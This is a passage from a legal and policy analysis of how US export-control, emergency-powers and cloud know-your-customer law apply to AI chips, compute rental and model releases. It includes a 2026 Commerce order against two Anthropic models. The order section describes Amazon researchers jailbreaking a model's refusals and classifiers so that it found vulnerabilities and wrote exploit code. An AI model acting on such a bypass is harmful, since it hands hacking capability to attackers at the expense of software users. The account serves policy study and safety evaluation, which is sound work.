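BIS created the other large gap through its own interpretation of the EAR. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received a service, and no item crossed a border. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

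The government has tried several ways to narrow this gap. The Biden administration proposed using IEEPA to require American cloud companies to check their customers. On the day the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that exporters and cloud companies might need a license if they knew their chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. That warning did not affect ordinary commercial customers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers.

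The November rule regulates the chips instead of the service. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. If a foreign data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a license for the change, even if it had no part in the original purchase. For this second requirement, BIS can rely on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a new use of an item that stays where it is.

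"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. That is a small fraction of the 100,000 chips that would have triggered a report under the proposed DPA rule. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS is therefore also restricting the training of much smaller models and the everyday running of finished ones.

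The rule in effect requires foreign data centers to identify their customers and look into who owns them, directly or indirectly. Operators cannot protect themselves by declining to ask, because the EAR treats awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge of it. They may also have to learn what their customers use the chips for. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so a data center that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese video app company needs to know whether the company is ranking videos or training a language model.

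A customer could still split its work among several data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together data centers that share resources and operate as a unified whole. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, it would have 7,000 chips, but each data center would apparently stay below the threshold. That arrangement would be awkward for a single large training run but would work well for answering users' questions.

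Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is most exposed to a legal challenge over these existing arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about their earlier legal status contestable, and companies that relied on the 2009 advice can say that BIS had told them the practice was lawful. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), in which committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, does not help BIS, because calling the practice a loophole implies that the law used to allow it. A challenger could also argue that the House would probably not have passed a bill on remote access if ECRA already covered it. The government's best answer is that the bill would cover remote access itself, while the rule covers only the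 export and transfer of chips.

### The same cluster in Texas and in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American cloud company plans a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. An American developer will rent all of it for a 29-day training run of 10^26 operations. Afterward, the cloud company will rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company for a language model. The cloud company could build the cluster in Texas or in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates.

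| Step | In Texas | In Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the chips | No license | A license, which can require security measures, customer checks and regular reports |
| Government inspection | No right of entry under ECRA merely because the company owns the chips | Checks before and after shipment, if the Emirati government cooperates |
| The developer's training run | No license or report | No separate license, but BIS could have limited such runs in the license for the chips |
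| Selling some chips to a local company | No license | BIS's permission, because this is an in-country transfer |
| Renting 1,000 chips to the Chinese company | Apparently no license | A license, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP |

The strangest result, in the last row, is that export law seems to leave a Chinese company freer to rent American chips in Texas than in Abu Dhabi, provided that it has no forbidden military or weapons purpose. BIS wrote the November rule to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries, but a chip that has always been in Texas has not been exported, reexported or transferred in-country.

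BIS has already used its power to set conditions on Gulf projects. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Measured by TPP, 35,000 GB300s are comparable to at least 80,000 H100s. BIS could set similar terms for a cluster that an American company owns, including a duty to report large training runs or get approval before starting one.

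BIS could also try to learn about domestic projects by granting the Abu Dhabi license only if the cloud company also reports on its clusters in Texas. The Diffusion Rule's requirement that a company keep half of its capacity in the United States is a partial precedent. BIS would have to explain how reports on the Texas clusters protect the exported chips or serve another purpose of ECRA, and the company could avoid the condition by giving up the foreign project. BIS could not impose the condition on a developer that builds only in the United States, because that developer would not need an export license.

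## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and the voluntary reviews that followed

Export controls barely apply to training an AI model inside the United States, but the Commerce Department has more to regulate once a developer offers the finished model to foreign customers. In June 2026 the department issued an export order against Anthropic that took two of the world's most capable AI models out of service within hours. No administration has used an existing power over AI faster or more drastically. The government and Anthropic settled the dispute in 18 days, before any court had decided whether the order was lawful.

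### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

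Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

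The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

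Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For the next four days, the Commerce Department decided by name which organizations could use Mythos 5, a commercial product.

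Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to his letter, the company committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

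Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models, along with dedicated staff and significant computing power for government research. BIS obtained these terms without granting a license, though it might have asked for similar ones as license conditions.

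### The government's case for acting

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and described export controls as a reluctant last resort. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

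That risk was plausible. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, a serious jailbreak could give those abilities to a foreign intelligence service with only a subscription.

But there is little evidence that this jailbreak did so. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed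 that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public evidence supports improving the classifier much more clearly than it supports a worldwide ban.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles such assessments. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

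In a letter dated June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked what evidence supported the order and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had held other companies' models to the same standard.

### Two legal grounds, neither a good fit

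Lutnick relied on Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, and on Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out both grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

A letter under Section 4817 can cover only technology that officials have already identified through an interagency process with public comment. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments a part in that process. Kessler's statement therefore weakens the government's case on this ground, because it is hard to see how an interagency process could have identified the models if the other departments did not review them. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not remove the comment requirement, which comes from ECRA itself.

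Congress limited interim controls to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The department could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment, and point out that in 2018 it asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included machine learning. But asking about a whole field of research does not identify a particular technology within it. Under the section, the department must also consider which countries face export restrictions and who will use the technology, but Lutnick applied the same requirement to Canada as to North Korea.

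The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote Section 744.22 in 2021 to carry out ECRA's instruction to control American support for foreign military intelligence services, according to its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The current text, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It covers users such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. BIS may send a letter about "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users, wherever those users are.

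The government's best explanation for including all foreign nationals is diversion. A GRU officer might subscribe to Fable 5 through a front company in Dubai or under a stolen identity, so blocking only the listed countries would not have kept him out. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive online service. It also doesn't explain why the order covered only foreigners, since a spy could just as easily use an American's account.

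The mismatch is worse because the section requires BIS to presume that it will refuse a license, which makes sense for sales to the GRU but not for sales to a Canadian software company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. A letter limited to the listed countries and suspected front companies would have been much easier to defend.

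### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Both grounds require an export, reexport or in-country transfer. For foreign nationals inside the United States, that means a deemed export, so the question is whether Anthropic "released" controlled technology or source code to them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The answer therefore depends on what the foreign person actually gets:

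| What the foreign person gets | Is it a release of controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| Direct access to the model weights | Probably, if the weights are controlled, because they are the closest thing to the technology itself |
| An ordinary answer, such as a summary of a contract | Almost certainly not |
| An answer explaining how to build a tool for breaking into computers | Possibly, if the information is necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
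| The ability to ask the model questions | Probably not, on BIS's past interpretations |

The last row matters most, because Lutnick restricted all access to the models. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release if that access reveals nothing. Its earlier advice on cloud computing, including a third opinion in 2011, supports the same conclusion for software that customers use remotely. BIS still had all three opinions on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

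The government could respond that access lets foreigners copy a model through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished piece of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to something like its source code. The risk of distillation is a better reason to restrict customers who send millions of suspicious queries than to cut off someone who asks one question.

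The department would have had a stronger case under Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous answers, because the EAR already control some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. But Lutnick named the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown notes, identified no controlled item that they help people develop, produce or use. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI.

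Barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the weights was probably the most defensible part of the order, since they could get the technology itself. It may also have been the most counterproductive, since Rozenshtein warned that it could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5.

Anthropic could also have invoked the exception for published software and information, because it had offered Fable 5 to the general public. It had not published the weights, so the exception does not clearly apply, but the argument still creates a dilemma for the government. If using Fable 5 reveals its technology, Anthropic had arguably published that technology by selling access to almost anyone, and if it doesn't, there was no release. The government could reply that Anthropic restricts who may subscribe and what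 they may do with the answers. The government faces no such dilemma over Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Section 4817 also forbids the department to control anything that falls under IEEPA's exceptions, one of which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. Congress wrote this limit into the section that Lutnick cited, although the Harvard essay says the EAR lack it. The essay may be right about the EAR in general. Courts have not settled whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

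### The customer who sued

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, so a long court fight over its best products would have been costly even if it won.

One of Anthropic's customers, a Canadian litigation software company called Legion LegalTech, did sue. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to restore its access to Fable 5, saying it needed access to prevent the destruction of its business while the case went on, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). Legion argues that the order exceeds the department's authority under the statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

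The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, has produced no reported ruling. Because ECRA blocks ordinary claims under the APA, Legion has to show a constitutional violation or an extreme legal error, a test the Chinese textile company failed in 2022. Legion argues that access is not an export. That argument fits the test better than a complaint about weak evidence would, because it concerns the limits of the department's power.

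Since the withdrawal on June 30, the government can also argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The government made a similar argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), after it removed a man from the No Fly List during his lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Legion can point out that Lutnick expressly reserved the right to impose the controls again. But a judge may be reluctant to rule on an order that lasted less than three weeks, and may find its return too speculative.

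### From voluntary review to permission

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover. Trump needed little statutory power for this because he was instructing agencies and inviting companies to take part.

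The executive order provided that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick's June letter did not violate that provision, which limits only what the executive order itself authorizes, not the department's powers under ECRA. But the letter showed that companies could not rely on the provision as a promise that the government would impose no such requirement.

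On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, so government review had delayed general release by at least 12 days.

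Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, treats the episode as the start of a de facto licensing system. The timing supports him but does not prove that the Anthropic order changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI might have accepted a limited preview anyway, since it was already discussing its plans with the government, and the executive order had envisaged early access for "trusted partners" before Lutnick sent his letter.

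Kessler's testimony is better evidence. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who ignore the executive order's process now know this. The program is hard to call voluntary when the head of the enforcing agency has told Congress what may happen to companies that stay out.

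Under a licensing law, a developer usually knows which standard it must meet, when to expect an answer and how to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives developers any of these protections. A developer that agrees to delay a release also has no formal order to challenge. It might rely on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to suppress speech indirectly. The developer would have to prove that officials had threatened it and that releasing a model is speech. The second point remains disputed.

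As a more open alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control based on technical features, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government. Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that officials use blunt tools because they lack both a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems they find.

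On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Because an accord rests on the companies' consent, it can cover matters that no statute reaches, including training in the United States. But it gives the president no new power over a company that refuses to join or later withdraws. To compel that company, officials would still need a statute such as ECRA or the DPA, because the executive order alone would not be enough.

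The threat behind the voluntary system may also weaken. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship or residence could obey an order like the June letter and keep serving Americans. Losing its foreign revenue would still be a severe penalty, but BIS could no longer use an export order to take the model off the domestic market.

### What the order left running

Lutnick's order restricted access to two finished models but did not restrict any chips. Anthropic kept the weights, its data centers and its other models, and the order did not stop its American staff from training a successor. Shutting down a popular model also frees the chips that ran it, which Anthropic could have used to run older models or train new ones.

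A purely domestic training run involves no export, so the department could not stop one directly by letter. At most, it could require a license before a developer's foreign employees see the weights of an unfinished model. Many researchers at the leading laboratories are foreign, so this could slow a project considerably by removing people from it. A company with enough American engineers could still continue the run with as many chips as before.

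The legal theory behind the letter could have extended to compute. If letting a foreigner query a model is an export, letting a foreigner rent the chips might be one too. BIS did not adopt that reading in its November rule on remote access, which left open the gap for foreigners renting clusters in Texas.

Officials also knew much more about Fable 5 than they would normally know about a training run. They had tested the model before its release, Anthropic had announced it publicly, and Amazon's researchers had found a specific flaw. A company can begin a training run without telling anyone but its staff and suppliers. To stop the run, officials would first have to find out about it, most likely from a report under Section 705 of the DPA or from the cloud company that supplies the chips.

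## How far do emergency economic powers reach into cloud computing?

Cloud companies know when someone rents a large cluster, so officials can ask them for early notice of a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, report on them and cut them off. It could close a gap in the export rules, which apparently let a Chinese company rent chips in Texas without a license. But IEEPA applies only where a foreigner has an interest in the property or transaction, so it gives the president very little power over an American developer that trains on its own chips, even if the president declares an emergency over AI.

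### Threat, emergency and foreign interest

IEEPA requires an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Once the president declares an emergency over such a threat, he may use the law's powers only to deal with that threat. An emergency over foreign hacking, for example, doesn't entitle him to protect American cloud companies from competition.

Under these emergency powers, the president may investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit almost any dealing, including the use or transfer of property, "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". The dealing must involve "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Treasury's sanctions rules count contracts and services as property, so a foreign company that rents a computing cluster has an interest in the arrangement even if it owns none of the chips.

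IEEPA also lets the president require anyone to keep records of the transactions it covers and to report on them under oath before, during or after they take place. This is a simpler basis for requiring reports than Section 705 of the DPA, because officials don't have to connect their questions to defense production.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act by 2024.

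### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. It widened the exception in 1994. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

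The exception for informational materials may protect much of what an AI model produces. If a student in France asks Claude to summarize a treaty, Anthropic sends text across a border, which looks like an export of information. However, the Treasury Department's sanctions rules protect only works that are "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, which excludes an article that a customer commissions. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so the government could argue that its answers are unprotected too. But Congress put no such limit in the statute, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to the Treasury's reading.

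Model weights would pass the Treasury's test because they exist before the developer sends them anywhere, but people can't read them, and they work more like a machine part than a magazine. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exception covers a transfer of weights abroad. Congress also excluded from the exception some exports that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, so the exception is unlikely to protect a model's detailed instructions for making a nerve agent.

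Computing power is not information, so a rule about renting chips should usually fall outside IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Treasury's Iran sanctions rules treat leasing telecommunications capacity as unprotected, and leasing a cluster is similar. But the exception also bars the government from regulating the exchange of information "indirectly", which can still cause it trouble. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok, and the Commerce Department's list of forbidden dealings included internet hosting for the app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions because cutting off those services would indirectly stop users from exchanging information. A foreign company that rents an American cluster to run a public chatbot could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker for a company still training its model, because no one is yet using the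 model to exchange information.

### From hackers' servers to training runs

The government's main attempt to apply IEEPA to cloud computing began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which relied on a cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and would let the department restrict some of those customers.

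President Biden kept the order and added to it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which also created the DPA reports. The new order required Commerce to make cloud companies report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. Foreign resellers of American computing power would have to check their customers too.

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed know-your-customer rule that it published on January 29, 2024. The rule would have worked like this:

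1. An American cloud company finds out whether each new customer is American, along with the customer's "beneficial owners". These are individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it.
2. If any of them is foreign, the company collects names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and verifies identities before opening the account.
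3. The company keeps these records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account. Every year it certifies to Commerce that its checks meet the standard.
4. It makes its foreign resellers run equivalent checks. If a reseller fails to correct a known problem, the company must end the relationship within 30 days.
5. If it knows that a foreign customer is using its machines to train a model of the kind the rule covers, it reports the customer's details and the existence of the training run.

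Willful violations could have brought IEEPA's criminal penalties, which are as severe as ECRA's.

The report on a training run would have identified who was training a model but included little about the model itself. Commerce asked the public what else it should require, and planned to publish the technical conditions that would make a model reportable at a later date. Biden's order had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations on a large cluster. A provider could not have avoided reporting through deliberate ignorance, which the proposal treated as knowledge, as the export rules do.

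The proposed rule's definitions left some ways around it. A company formed under American law counted as American, so a Chinese company could have rented computing power through a Delaware subsidiary. The provider would still have had to identify any foreign individual behind the subsidiary who met the ownership or control test. An American cloud company's foreign subsidiaries did not count as American providers, though a subsidiary that resold its parent's machines would have counted as a foreign reseller and had to check its customers.

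Commerce would also have gained the power to make providers refuse, close or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of hacking through American cloud services or of supplying those services to hackers. It could also act against customers from a whole country if many people there did either of these things. Officials would first have to investigate, consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. Their decision would take effect 30 days after publication.

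Training a large model would not have been enough to trigger a cut-off. According to AGORA's text of the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), Commerce could instead have responded to a worrying training run by recommending precautions to the cloud company or reviewing the transaction under separate rules on technology supply chains.

When Commerce first asked for comments on identity checks in 2021, some respondents warned that skilled hackers would evade them and that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but called the proposed measures ineffective.

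That objection is much stronger for hacking than for training. A hacker may need only a few servers for a week, and can pay with a stolen card. A customer that wants 100,000 H100s for 29 days has to pay about $139 million, and few companies can supply them. Commerce estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many resellers it covered. A customer could hardly rent a cluster that size unnoticed, though it could hide its real owner behind a shell company.

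### An unfinished rule with half its authority

Commerce has not issued a final rule, almost six years after Trump signed Executive Order 13984. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he withdrew the instruction behind one part of the proposal, which was to collect reports on training runs and impose checks on foreign resellers. The other part rests on Trump's own order, which is still in force. In March 2026 he continued the cyber emergency for another year, and his Federal Register notice listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under it.

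Commerce could therefore finish the rules on identity checks and cut-offs without a new order. It would have a stronger legal basis for requiring training reports if the president issued a new order, which would not require a new statute. Commerce would probably also have to ask for public comments again, because the proposal is almost three years old and relied partly on an order that is no longer in force.

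Representative Josh Gottheimer's House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require checks on foreign customers. Cloud companies would have to tell intelligence agencies about customers linked to certain foreign entities, including companies under Chinese or Russian control. Commerce would have to ban any of those customers it found using American cloud services for hacking. The bill's full title refers to training AI models, but its text doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

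### Technology supply chains as a second route

In May 2019, Trump declared a separate emergency over foreign technology in American networks in Executive Order 13873. The Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continued it and again described the danger as the "unrestricted acquisition and use" of certain information and communications technology. The order covers technology designed, made or supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

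According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce can investigate a transaction on its own initiative or when another agency refers it. It can ban the transaction or impose conditions if it finds a risk of sabotage of American technology, a risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable danger to national security. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

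Executive Order 13873 mainly controls what adversaries supply to Americans. Commerce could use the order against a Chinese cloud company that rents out servers in California, or an American data center that installs Chinese networking equipment. The order is a poor fit for a Chinese customer that rents American chips from Amazon, because the customer is not supplying the technology. The cloud proposal, which concerns what Americans supply to foreigners, would have let Commerce refer such a case for review under the order's supply chain rules, but a referral cannot expand what those rules cover.

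The order could still give officials limited information about some domestic clusters. If a data center in Texas used Chinese network switches, Commerce might let the owner keep them on condition that inspectors could check their security. The inspectors would also learn something about the cluster's size. But the conditions would have to address the risk from the switches, and the owner could end the inspections by replacing the switches.

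### What the tariff ruling allows

The Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, is the most important decision on IEEPA in decades. In 2025 Trump had used the law to tax imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs, and then to tax imports from all trading partners at 10 percent or more, citing trade deficits.

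The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word that ordinarily includes controlling something or directing it by rule, but he wrote that it does not usually include taxing. The government could not name another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. No earlier president had used the law to impose a tariff.

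Roberts also looked at the verbs around "regulate", such as "investigate", "compel" and "prohibit". He described them as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". None of them raises revenue. The Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so its ruling settles more about charges than about other measures:

| Measure for foreign customers of American clouds | Basis in IEEPA | Position after the ruling |
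|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and reports on training runs | "Investigate" and the reporting clause | Unaffected |
| A license before renting a large cluster | "Licenses", "regulate" and "prohibit" | Probably lawful if it deals with the declared threat |
| Cutting off a customer | "Prohibit" | Unaffected, apart from the exception for information |
| A charge for each hour of chip use, to raise revenue | None | Almost certainly unlawful |

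A president might want to charge for compute because it could discourage large foreign training runs and raise money, but the charge would fail for the same reason the tariffs did. Roberts rejected the argument that a tariff must be lawful because it is milder than the ban IEEPA allows. The government might still collect a compute charge for some time before a final ruling. Lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, which stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

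The justices split on the major questions doctrine. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied it. The three liberal justices found the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result. The three dissenters, led by Brett Kavanaugh, would not have applied it to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected any exception for emergency laws, but he relied heavily on the Constitution giving Congress the power to tax. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

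A know-your-customer rule should survive under any of these approaches, since presidents have regularly used IEEPA to control dealings with foreigners. A general licensing system for AI training would be much more vulnerable because it would have no precedent under IEEPA and would involve vast sums. Roberts pointed to the stakes in earlier cases that the government had lost, including $430 billion in student loans. The liberal justices' votes would be harder to predict because, as Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion, they had read other broadly worded statutes generously, including one for emergencies.

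### Foreign customers and foreign investors

The Chinese company in the earlier example rents 1,000 H100s in Texas to train a language model. Its rental contract is a foreign interest, so the president could require the cloud company to report the customer, get a license or end the contract. It is less clear whether the measure would deal with a declared emergency. At 40 percent of top speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, roughly an eighth of Biden's temporary threshold. Commerce would need a much lower threshold to learn of this run, and would have to explain how such a small model could help hackers.

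The president could declare a new emergency over Chinese military use of American computing power. The threat and the customer would then both be foreign, as IEEPA requires. He could also set looser terms for customers from friendly countries, such as asking a Japanese company only for a report.

Foreign investment in an American laboratory gives the president a weaker basis for regulating its computing. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Its OpenAI shares are plainly foreign property, so the president could regulate their purchase, or SoftBank's access to technical information, if a declared threat justified it. It is less clear that SoftBank has an interest in the chips OpenAI uses or in its training runs. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court explained that owning shares in a company does not by itself make the shareholder an owner of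 the company's assets.

The government would answer that IEEPA covers property in which foreigners have "any interest". In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an American charity, reasoning that foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned. But that charity existed to spend its money abroad, while a laboratory runs its data centers for its own business. A small foreign stake would also be a poor reason to control a whole company. The government's case would be stronger if a Chinese company owned most of the laboratory and could direct what it trained.

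Even then, the order would have to address a foreign threat, and a Japanese shareholder's investment does not make an American model more dangerous. Congress has also created a separate process for risky foreign investments, run by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and a judge might ask why the president had not used it.

### Would an AI emergency reach an American laboratory's own chips?

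The hardest case is one in which the president declares a national emergency over advanced AI and orders an American company to stop training a model in Texas. The company owns its chips, employs Americans and uses American money.

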